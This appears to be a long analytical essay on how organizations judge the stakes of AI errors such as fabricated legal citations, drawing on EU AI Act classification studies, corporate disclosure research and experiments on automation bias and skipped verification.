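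Two of the best-known failures, the Air Canada and *Mata* errors, can't have happened this way because they date from 2022 and 2023, before the Act entered into force in August 2024. Sullivan & Cromwell told its lawyers to check every citation from an AI program, regardless of how a regulator might classify the tool. Legal classes may plausibly make deployers less careful, and more companies could make this mistake as the 2027 deadline approaches, but so far this is a guess. To test it, researchers would need companies' internal lists of AI uses, the checks applied to each, and the consequences of the errors that went uncaught.

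### What large companies report about AI risk

Companies rarely publish such lists, but they do publish annual reports. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks. The sample included the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. An AI model classified the relevant passages, and people checked the results.

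| Risk | Acknowledged by the 100 largest | Estimate for the 1,000 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |
| No AI risk at all | 32% | 62% |

"False information" here means anything incorrect that an AI system inadvertently generates or spreads, including invented citations and refund rules. Experts in a related survey ranked it among the five risks likely to cause the most severe harm by 2030. Of the 100 largest companies, 96 were using AI in their operations, products or services, but only 16 mentioned this risk.

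Companies mention discrimination, a central concern of the AI Act, more often than false information, as one would expect if legal classes shaped how they think about stakes. But they also mention cyberattacks and scams more often than false information, and these are mostly things that outsiders do to a company. Other explanations fit the pattern equally well, such as companies copying what their competitors disclose.

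Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used an AI model to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in the UK. The share of reports mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. But only 4.3% of the 2025 reports explained how the risk arises and gave concrete controls, measurable targets or the names of systems. Most of the others only named an area of risk. About a tenth of the 2025 reports raised "information integrity", but that category centers on misinformation and deepfakes, not on errors in a company's own answers. Such errors may appear under operational and technical risks, which 24.2% of reports mentioned. The category figures are rough because the model's labels often differed from the human annotator's.

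Actual incidents hardly appear in the reports. The model found possible accounts of harm in seven of the 9,821, and a manual review confirmed incidents caused by AI in only four. Jaworski and Sutton warn that this almost certainly reflects where companies report incidents, not how often they happen. A company can also recognize a risk and manage it well without telling investors. Annual reports are for shareholders, and an $812 refund is far too small to matter to an airline's shareholders.

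## Why a label on a tool misses the stakes of its use

A company can put an AI tool in the correct legal class, or in a sensible internal tier, and still misjudge the stakes of the most serious things the tool writes. The label describes the tool and its general purpose, but the loss from an error depends on the particular statement and what someone does with it.

### One label, many statements

Suppose a sales manager asks a general assistant to turn meeting notes into an email to a customer. The email thanks the customer, summarizes the discussion and says that the customer can cancel the contract until 31 March. A slightly garbled summary would do little harm, but if the real deadline is 1 March, the customer may miss it and have to pay for another year. The same tool wrote all of this in answer to one request. Labeling the tool low-stakes would overlook the risk of a wrong date, while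 labeling it high-stakes would require someone to check even the sentences where a mistake matters little.

Some providers try to limit the stakes by stating what a tool is not for. General-purpose language models come with warnings against using them for clinical decisions, yet the public increasingly uses them that way, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on patient information. Instructions to the model may not prevent this either. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output*, tested two popular models when the US Food and Drug Administration had not authorized any language model to support clinical decisions. Both readily gave the kind of advice that would normally make software a medical device. They did so even when told not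 to, most often in simulated emergencies, according to Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but doctors in a hurry can still ask them for clinical advice.

Labels also don't help with tools that nobody has classified. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only generative AI website approved for government staff, made up 6% of their use of popular generative AI sites from April to August 2025. Unapproved sites made up the other 94%, which even a perfect classification of Copilot Chat would not have covered. The audit does not show what staff used those sites for, so much of that use may have been trivial. In an interview for *Enterprise Architecture as a Dynamic Capability for Scalable and Sustainable Generative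 AI* (2025), one participant from a large organization said that part of the major challenge was finding out who is using generative AI.

### When the use changes after approval

An organization usually approves a tool once, for the uses it has in mind at the time. Four kinds of change can later raise the stakes, some much easier to notice than others.

| Change after approval | Who is likely to notice |
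|---|---|
| A colleague forwards a draft or publishes an internal note | Often only that colleague |
| The tool gains permission to send email, pay refunds or buy things | The administrator who grants the permission |
| The provider updates the model | Anyone who reruns the original tests |
| Users start asking about more serious matters | Anyone who reads the logs |

Forwarding is the hardest to notice because the tool doesn't change, as with the associate's note that ended up in a brief. The EU AI Act's concept of "substantial modification" covers changes to a system after its release, but copying a paragraph changes only who relies on that text.

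Giving an AI tool new permissions can raise the expected loss from its errors even if the cost of each error stays the same. Suppose an assistant drafts replies about refunds, 2% of the drafts are false, and sending a false reply costs $800. An employee who reads each draft before sending it catches 80% of the false ones, so the expected loss is $3.20 per reply. If the company then lets the assistant send replies itself, nobody checks them first, so the expected loss rises to $16 per reply.

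Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that the legal position of an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out actions with little human involvement, depends on its field, the actions it can take in the outside world, and whose rights those actions affect. Most agents have similar designs, so knowing an agent's design is little help in working out which law applies. They advise providers to start with a full inventory of an agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This would also be a good start for a deployer estimating stakes, who can judge possible losses better from knowing that a tool can issue refunds than from knowing that it is a "customer-service assistant".

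Under the taxonomy that Nannini and colleagues propose, a customer-service agent that answers questions can also be allowed to pay refunds without moving to a higher risk class under the Act, even though its mistakes can now cost the company money. It becomes high-risk only if the company connects it to decisions about credit or insurance.

Model updates are easier to test for. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when AI systems should answer and when they should pass a request on, recommends running the same stored requests through the old and new versions. It measures drift as

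D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

where x is a request and g is what the system does with it, such as answer, abstain or escalate. If 12 of 1,000 stored requests lead to a different outcome, D is 1.2%, and somebody should look at those 12. But D only compares types of outcome. If a chatbot used to tell customers they had 30 days to claim a refund and now tells them 90, it answered both times and D is zero. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the answers for correctness as well. Stored requests also can't show that users have begun asking about something new, which is a reason to follow its advice to add fresh requests to each test.

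### Averages hide the rare costly error

Even an accurate estimate of a tool's average stakes can lead to the wrong safeguards. Suppose a law firm's assistant produces 100,000 citations a year. Of these, 99,000 go into internal notes, with $20 at stake per citation, and 1,000 go into court filings, with $10,000 at stake per citation. The average is about $120. If 2% of citations are false and a $5 check catches 90% of errors, a check pays for itself only when more than $278 is at stake. The firm therefore labels the assistant low-stakes and checks none of its citations, including those in court filings.

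| Policy (illustrative) | Cost of checks | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $239,600 | $239,600 |
| Check everything | $500,000 | $23,960 | $523,960 |
| Check only the filings | $5,000 | $59,600 | $64,600 |

With a single label for the whole tool, the firm can only check everything or check nothing. The firm is right that checking everything would be worse, but both options cost several times as much as checking only the 1% that matters.

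Error rates can similarly mislead, because two tools can make the same number of mistakes with very different severity. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice from AI, gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. A tool that causes ten mild harms scores 10, while one that causes eight mild and two severe harms scores 56, even though both cause ten harms. The weights are a rough guide to relative harm, since the researchers chose them partly to keep the ranking of models stable and did not derive them from measured losses.

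It is less certain how much AI models differ in this way. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 questions to 21 models with downloadable weights and scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% wrong on this deliberately difficult test. But according to the fitted curves, errors became about 13 times rarer with each extra point of severity for Ministral and only 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's errors would more often be severe.

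Wang reports clear differences in the severity of errors in 85 of 210 pairs of models with similar error rates, and says the count comes from human ratings. That number is hard to accept, because people rated answers from only 15 models, which form 105 pairs, and only about 35 answers per model. With AI judges, the count was 31. The ranking of models also changed greatly when Wang merged the scale's nine steps into five. The study gives some reason to think that equally inaccurate models differ in how severe their errors are, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two of them.

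Wang also tried to predict how many severe errors the models would make on hard questions from their errors on easy ones, and the forecast was too low for 17 of the 21. A company that pilots a tool on routine requests may therefore underestimate how many severe errors it will make on hard ones. Severity here means how wrong an answer is, not how much harm it does. Changing a deadline from 1 March to 31 March is a smaller factual error than inventing a medieval poet, but it can harm a customer far more.

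Purchasing scores can also hide a serious fault in an average. Before recommending 20 AI scribes to doctors, Ontario tested them on simulated conversations between doctors and patients, which the scribes turn into notes. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that nine of the 20 fabricated information and suggested changes to treatment plans, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed important mental-health details. Slight errors in most sentences of a note are harmless, but a wrong drug name can harm the patient.

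All 20 won approval, probably in part because accuracy counted for relatively little in the assessment of vendors, which the auditor criticized, according to CP24 (2026). If accuracy carries 10% of the marks, for example, a vendor can score zero on it and still get 90% overall. The auditor recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting a minimum pass mark for it, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The pass mark matters more, because it stops good results elsewhere from offsetting an error such as a wrong drug. The tools may have improved since, as the findings apply to products in use up to the summer of 2025 and the technology changes quickly (C.D. Howe Institute, 2026).

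### How well people apply the classes

A label may be wrong from the start if people find even the legal classes hard to apply. To study this at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built an online questionnaire that leads users through the EU AI Act's classification. They then tried it with 78 employees of a global company.

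In the first phase, 11 people each classified a real AI project while researchers watched. Ten answered a follow-up survey, and half agreed they felt confident using the tool without help. In the second phase, 67 people worked alone, and 21 said some questions were difficult. Nine of those 21 reported trouble with the question about whether a system needs an outside assessment under any other EU product law. Respondents rated access to an expert as the most helpful kind of support, although only about 9% clicked to get the contact details.

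People found it easiest to classify systems with a clear purpose. They struggled with unfinished systems and those with many functions, which suggests that a general assistant would be hard to label. When asked about prohibited practices, some also considered how somebody might misuse the system, although the question was about its intended use. That was the wrong answer under the Act, but a deployer estimating losses would have good reason to think about misuse.

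The study measured difficulty and confidence, not accuracy. Schnitzer and colleagues saw several people misclassify their systems but did not report how often this happened. The 21 who noticed a difficulty may not be the ones who made mistakes, since someone who misreads a legal term can answer quickly and feel sure.

*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues, 2024) did measure accuracy, using a draft of the Act. The researchers asked 16 people who worked with AI, seven of them with a legal background, to classify four systems from the legal text and then four others with a decision tree. They scored only the cases that the draft dealt with, such as a spam filter. Participants got 65.6% of these right without the tree and 71.9% with it.

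The gain is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants got 23 of 32 answers right with the tree and 21 of 32 without it, and they always used the tree second, after some practice. The more useful finding is that people who work with AI got about three in ten of the supposedly obvious cases wrong. Even with the tree, nearly half put a system that recognizes patients' emotions in too low a class, reasoning that it was meant to help patients and would not seriously violate their rights.

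Participants also disagreed with one another. Hanif and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. With the tree, alpha was 0.44 for the obvious cases and 0.09 for the others, down from 0.23 without it. The sample was small and the final Act is different, but two departments that each classify their own tools could easily reach different answers.

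### What the startup figures count

Studies of many AI systems have run into the same uncertainty. In March 2023 the German organization appliedAI (2023), in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, classified about 100 systems under the draft texts then being negotiated. It rated 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk but could not classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The final law replaced those drafts, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

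Its sister organization, appliedAI Institute for Europe, repeated the exercise under the final Act. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) examined 628 German AI startups with 2,451 uses between them. Of the 559 startups it could classify, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk. The report concludes that the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk does not hold for German startups.

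The two figures measure different things. The Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, while the report classifies each startup by its riskiest use. The startups had about four uses each. If each use independently had a 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of startups would have at least one high-risk use, so the report's result could fit within the Commission's range. A startup's uses are probably similar, which would make the share per use higher than 7%. The report also left out the Act's exemptions for narrow or preparatory tasks, so it overcounts high-risk startups by an unknown amount. And the startups' uses are not a random sample of the AI that organizations use.

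Labeling a tool by its riskiest use is sensible for estimating a startup's legal costs. But using this method to guide checking would repeat the problem with the law firm's assistant, because one serious use would give all four uses the same label.

The institute collected the descriptions from company websites and had five AI models vote on each use. Two reviewers then checked every result. The vote matched the final human label for 89.6% of the startups, but the reviewers had seen the models' answer first, which may have influenced them. They overruled 55 of the models' 197 high-risk labels, changing 49 of them to low-risk, and never moved a startup up to high-risk. The models may have been cautious enough to catch every high-risk case, or the reviewers may have looked less carefully at startups that the models had not labeled high-risk.

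The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones would probably interpret the law better, but they still couldn't supply facts missing from a website. For example, the appliedAI Institute for Europe could not classify a platform that analyzes batteries, because its risk class depends on whether it performs a safety function. Software that analyzes documents may be low-risk in marketing and high-risk in human resources. The institute concludes that reliable classification still needs people with both legal and technical knowledge, and advises startups to repeat the classification as their products change.

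Another test, *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), used an AI model to sort invented scenarios into the Act's classes. It was easier to recognize prohibited and high-risk systems than to tell limited risk from minimal risk, a distinction the Act defines less clearly. The labels are least clear below the high-risk class, where the law firm's research assistant and the airline's chatbot both fall.

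All these studies test whether participants can assign AI systems to legal classes, not whether they can judge the harm a false statement would do. A participant could classify every chatbot correctly and still not know how a wrong refund rule affects a customer. An employee who handles refunds every day may not understand the term "safety component" but know exactly which wrong answers would do serious harm. A direct test would give employees real AI outputs, ask them to estimate the harm from an error in each, and compare their estimates with actual losses.

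### Would finer sorting be affordable?

The law firm in the example would save $175,000 a year if it could pick out the 1,000 citations that go into filings. It has 100,000 citations to sort, so it can spend up to $1.75 on each. Participants in the study by Hanif and colleagues took about 100 seconds per case. At that speed and $60 an hour, sorting each citation would cost $1.67, so having a person sort them all would barely save money even if the person never made a mistake.

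A sorter who made as many mistakes as those participants would lose the firm money. Suppose the sorter recognizes 72% of the citations in filings but also flags 28% of the harmless ones. The correct flags are worth $126,000, but the needless checks cost about $129,000 more than they save, so the firm loses about $3,000 even before paying the sorter.

Software can sort statements for much less. *HalluDetect* (2025), which looks for false statements in conversations with legal chatbots, has a language model score each one from 1 to 5 for severity and drops those below 4. The result depends on how well the model judges severity. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), AI judges rated the risks in medical answers. Their agreement on severity, again measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.71 for statements about dosage, where the wording gives clear cues,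 but only 0.19 for those about high-alert medication, drugs that can cause serious harm when used incorrectly. Automatic sorting may therefore be least reliable for some of the statements that most need it.

Weighting errors by how much harm they do can also reduce the amount of work an AI system may do unaided. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) studied systems that answer questions about medical images and looked for the largest share of the work they could handle with an error rate of at most 20%. Weighting the most harmful errors nine times as heavily as the least harmful roughly halved that share on one set of images and slightly raised it on another. The effect therefore depends on whether a system is weak on the questions that matter most, which a deployer has to measure for its own work.

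Labeling each use of a tool is a cheaper compromise. A company with four uses for a tool needs four labels instead of one, which takes minutes if the people doing it know the work. Extra high-risk labels under the AI Act would be expensive. The appliedAI Institute for Europe reports that a study for the Commission put the first-year cost of compliance for one product at €216,000 to €319,000 in a company of 50 people. But an internal label can lead to a check that costs as little as $5.

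Even when a company labels each use of a tool, somebody can later copy a note into a brief, where the note's label no longer fits. To address this, the company can check text at the point where it passes to a more serious use, such as when a lawyer files it, an employee publishes it or software sends it to a customer. The law firm then doesn't have to sort through 100,000 citations to find the 1,000 that matter, because those all pass through the filing step, whatever label the tool had when it wrote them. The check can still fail, as it did at Sullivan & Cromwell, where a review at that step missed the errors.

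## Why people who know the stakes still skip the check

Better labels and checks at the point of filing prevent errors only if people carry out the checks. Sullivan & Cromwell told its lawyers to verify every citation from an AI program and still filed false ones. Many organizations may judge the stakes correctly but fail to act on them. If so, more time, easier checks and a clear rule about who does the checking would help them more than finer risk classes.

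### What lawyers told the courts

Lawyers who file invented citations often have to explain themselves to a judge in writing. For *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (2025), the news site 404 Media started from Charlotin's database, which then held just over 410 cases, and pulled the court records of dozens of US cases in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologized. The lawyers' reasons fall roughly into four groups.

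| Reason | Example | What went wrong, if true |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | A California lawyer, fined $10,000, had not known that AI often fabricates sources | Wrong error rate |
| Time pressure | An Indiana lawyer had three days to file and did not carefully review a paralegal's draft | Skipped check |
| Delegation | A Florida lawyer working for free hired a freelance paralegal and never reviewed the authorities in the draft | Skipped check, or too much trust in a person |
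| Trust in a product | A Louisiana lawyer verified citations with Westlaw Precision, not realizing that it included AI-assisted research | Wrong error rate |

Many of the explanations combine several reasons. A South Carolina lawyer, for example, blamed haste and a naive understanding of the technology. 404 Media found that lawyers most often blamed their assistants.

These are excuses from people facing punishment. A lawyer does better by pleading ignorance than by admitting to filing something he knew might be false, so court records probably understate how often people knowingly skip a check. The records also can't rule out that lawyers misjudged the stakes, because few would tell a judge that a filing had seemed unimportant. Some of the excuses are hard to believe. One New York lawyer said he didn't know AI tools could fabricate cases, but also suggested that malware had changed his citations.

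Ignorance has become a weaker defense since Steven Schwartz used it in *Mata*. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists guidance issued since 2024 by the American Bar Association and several state bars that lawyers should understand the limits of generative AI before using it for clients. A lawyer may still not know those limits, but fewer judges will accept that as an excuse.

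### When checking uses up the time saved

Lawyers use AI largely to save time, and checking its output uses up some of the time saved. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Yuvaraj argues that the more efficient AI makes legal work, the more lawyers need to check by hand, so its net value is often negligible. He reasons that AI has no means of determining whether a statement is true and that lawyers have unusually strict duties of honesty. In a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls the argument a hypothesis.

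Checking citations could use up the time that AI saves. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI research tools, expects AI to free up about four hours a week for a typical lawyer (Roberts, 2025, *Will AI hold up in court?*). If opening a cited case and reading the relevant part takes ten minutes, checking 24 citations would take all four hours. Two documents of the length that ChatGPT models produced in the test by Liu and colleagues would contain about that many citations.

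*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply on the Canadian legal site Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long anything takes. It also argues that checking is part of a lawyer's job, since lawyers already verify memos from junior colleagues, and that editing a mediocre draft is faster than starting from nothing. A commenter answered that searching for a case that doesn't exist can take a long time, and that citations from a legal textbook don't cause this problem. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) takes a middle position, with light checking for low-stakes tasks and heavy checking for core legal work.

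The disagreement depends largely on whether lawyers would have read the cases anyway. If they would, reading them adds no work and most of the saving is real. But according to the same reply on Slaw, many litigators don't read the cases they rely on, and instead copy citations from old briefs or trust a publisher's summary. For them, reading every case is extra work. Their shortcut used to be safer, because a case copied from an old brief almost certainly existed, even if it didn't support the argument. A lawyer who keeps the habit after switching to a chatbot faces a much higher error rate.

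Yuvaraj's claim is probably too strong for work in which errors do little harm, because the checking rule requires little checking there. It is more convincing for court filings, and it suggests why a lawyer who knows the stakes might still skip the check. If a firm has already planned its staffing around the four saved hours, anyone who checks properly will look slow.

### Experiments with wrong advice

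AI-written text often looks finished and professional, which may make people less inclined to check it. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analyzed 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal advice. A minority compared answers from several models or asked other users before acting. Most accounts mentioned no check, though some of these people may have checked without saying so. The article concludes that people acted on the advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them.

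Experiments give better evidence, because researchers can plant errors and see who follows them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong.

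A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice 72% of the time, compared with 75% for people without a time limit. Time pressure made people less accurate overall, but not noticeably more trusting. Deadlines may still cause people in offices to skip checks because they don't have time to do them, as when a lawyer has an hour left and forty suspicious-looking cases to read.

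In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, up from 20% without the payments and feedback, but still followed most of it. Because they received both money and feedback, we can't tell whether they improved because the stakes were higher or because they saw how often the chatbot was wrong.

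*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested the effect of money more directly. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about obscure details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question.

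| | Declined to answer, no money at stake | Declined to answer, money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 32% | 41% |
| AI advice on request | 2% | 8% |

Having money at stake made people a little more careful. Those with access to AI advice asked for it less often and gave more correct answers (16% instead of 11%). But access to AI had a much larger effect than money, lowering the share of questions people declined to answer by 30 percentage points or more. In another experiment, without money at stake, AI access raised people's average confidence from about 30 to 76.

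The stake in the experiment was only ten cents, and people who had usually found AI reliable had some reason to trust it there too. Part of their mistake may therefore have been misjudging how often the AI was wrong. The experiment also measured only whether people held back an answer and did not test whether they would have looked it up.

One trial tested how flawed AI suggestions affect doctors, who know that errors can be serious. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the 2025 trial, which involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3%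 on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

The trial shows that trained doctors still followed bad advice. It had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have helped. The patients were also fictitious, and the doctors may take more care when a real person could be hurt.

People may also trust AI most when they most need to check it. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, users are more likely to defer to an automated recommendation when it is harder to verify independently. A busy reviewer might look up a case name, which takes seconds, but accept the AI's description of what the court decided, which takes longer to check.

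### After a run of correct answers

Charlotin told the US broadcaster NPR that lawyers keep getting into trouble because AI is "just too good — but not perfect." Suppose a tool gets 1 citation in 500 wrong and a lawyer checks 11 per brief. The lawyer will find a false citation about once every 45 briefs, on average. Checking less is natural after months of finding nothing, because each clean brief is real evidence that the tool is reliable. But the lawyer may then ask about an obscure area of law, where the tool makes more mistakes.

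The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
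| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a smaller benefit among tutors. When an AI label was wrong, experienced tutors also answered wrongly 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for participants recruited online. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so their experiment can't show how much that order contributed to their errors. Measuring this would require a second group that saw wrong suggestions from the beginning.

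People who have encountered AI errors do seem to check more. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 law students, those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. Seeing a fake case may make students more careful, but students who check more will also find more fakes.

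### Products sold as reliable

Some lawyers knew that chatbots invent cases but thought they had bought a tool that didn't. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) quotes an attorney who had hesitated to use AI because of "horror stories" about invented case law. The vendor of a drafting program called EVE then gave presentations at the attorney's firm and assured staff that it had safeguards. The attorney understood the stakes and the general risk but misjudged the error rate of this product.

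Some vendors encouraged such mistakes. In 2024 LexisNexis claimed in a post that its Lexis+ AI tool delivered "hallucination-free" linked citations. It later changed the post's title to say "trustworthy" instead. One attorney quoted the original promise in court and still had to pay a $3,500 fine, according to LLRX. Other vendors, including Harvey, were open about their error rates.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of these claims, found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. But the measurements date from 2024, and LLRX says that citing them against vendors in 2026 is foolish because the tools are now much better.

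Two newer tests cover other systems. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three legal products and ChatGPT in July 2025 on 200 questions about US law that law firms supplied. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight research systems that look up legal texts before answering.

| Test | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Lexis and Thomson Reuters tools, 2024 | 17–33% of answers false or unsupported |
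| Vals AI | Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, July 2025 | 78–81% accuracy |
| Das and colleagues | Eight research systems using older models | 8–48% of answers with at least one unsupported claim |

The AI products in the Vals AI test also scored higher than lawyers working without generative AI, partly because the lawyers gave shorter answers that left things out. The result is encouraging, but vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a customer of Vals AI. In the test by Das and colleagues, the figure of 8% for answers containing any unsupported claim is doubtful. The same system contradicted the evidence in 16.6% of its answers to the same questions, and all of those should count as containing an unsupported claim.

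Neither test includes the current Westlaw and Lexis products, but court cases show that errors still reach filings. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). Demir reports that in October another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

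Even a 1% error rate justifies checking a court filing, so the exact figure matters little. For a client memo with much less at stake, buying a "reliable" product could reasonably change the decision about whether to check, if the buyer had a current error rate for it.

### Drafter, reviewer and signer

Several people often handle a filing, and each can assume that someone else has checked the citations. 404 Media describes a New York case in which a clerk drafted a document after using Google for research, and the lawyer reviewed and filed it without checking the citations. In Arizona, a lawyer said the firm had relied on an experienced brief writer's professionalism. Peter LoDuca also trusted his colleague in *Mata*.

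Adding reviewers helps only if they check the citations. If three people each independently catch half of the false citations, 12.5% get through. If each assumes that the others have checked, and so catches only a tenth, about 73% get through, even though the firm's review form still lists three reviewers.

The evidence for this comes mainly from the lawyers' own explanations, and blaming an assistant is convenient for them. But they also admitted that they signed without opening the cases, which they had no reason to invent.

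### Who gains from speed, and who pays

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers do check AI-written briefs, because the penalties courts impose for skipping the check outweigh the effort of doing it. But its evidence is sanctions and certification orders, which show that courts want lawyers to check and don't establish whether lawyers do.

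Whether a fine outweighs the time saved depends on the error rate. Suppose a brief has eleven citations, reading each case takes ten minutes, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Skipping the reading saves $550. If 2% of citations are false, there is about a 20% chance that the brief contains at least one. If courts notice half of such briefs and impose a $5,000 fine, as in *Mata*, the expected fine is $500, slightly less than the $550 saved.

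If a better tool gets only 0.2% of citations wrong, the expected fine falls to about $55. Getting caught would then have to cost the lawyer about $50,000 to justify checking the citations. Lost clients and a damaged reputation might well cost that much, but a lawyer who thinks only about the fine has less and less reason to check as the tools improve.

Billing also affects the incentive to check. A lawyer who charges by the hour can usually bill for checking, while a firm that charges a fixed fee benefits from any time it saves. Joe Patrice, an editor at Above the Law, told NPR that AI will probably push firms toward charging per item. That could make them more tempted to accept a first draft.

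Insurance could strengthen or weaken the incentive to check. If a policy covers AI errors at the same price no matter how carefully a company works, the company has less reason to pay for checks. Insurers are moving to exclude some of these losses. Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, released optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, according to Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that one of them removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an exclusion it calls "absolute", according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

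The Verisk exclusions apply to general liability policies. They could matter to a company whose chatbot gives dangerous health advice, but much less to an airline that misstates a refund rule, because a lost refund is not an injury or damage to property. Lawyers usually insure against mistakes under separate malpractice policies. An exclusion also applies equally to careful and careless companies, whereas a lower premium for documented checks would reward checking directly.

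### Telling a misjudgment from a skipped check

Surveys of lawyers often measure how many use AI, not how many check its output. Roberts cites a Federal Bar Association survey in which 21% of more than 2,800 legal professionals had used AI in their practice in 2024. In another, by the legal transcription company Rev, 48% used it for research. Roberts also writes that the vast majority of lawyers who use AI verify its citations, but gives no figure. Ryser and colleagues did ask about checking, but they surveyed AI users in general and relied on self-reports.

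*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people respond to false AI answers. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on the answer, but few measured whether people had doubted it first. None compared high-stakes and low-stakes subjects in the same experiment, so they can't show whether people check more when the stakes are higher.

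In a direct test, researchers would give lawyers a draft with planted false citations and record which cited cases the lawyers open. They would then change one condition at a time.

| Change | Likely cause of missed checks, if checking rises sharply |
|---|---|
| Say that the draft will go to a court | Misjudged stakes |
| Show how often the tool errs on similar questions | Misjudged error rate |
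| Allow more time, or link each citation to the case | Checking took too long |
| Name one person who must check | Everyone relied on someone else |

There is some evidence on the second and third changes. Blanchard and colleagues report that people caught more errors when they had a description of where an AI system tends to fail, while general warnings had weak and mixed effects. Links to sources, which make checking easier, were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. There is less evidence on the first change, since the stakes in the film questions rose by only ten cents.

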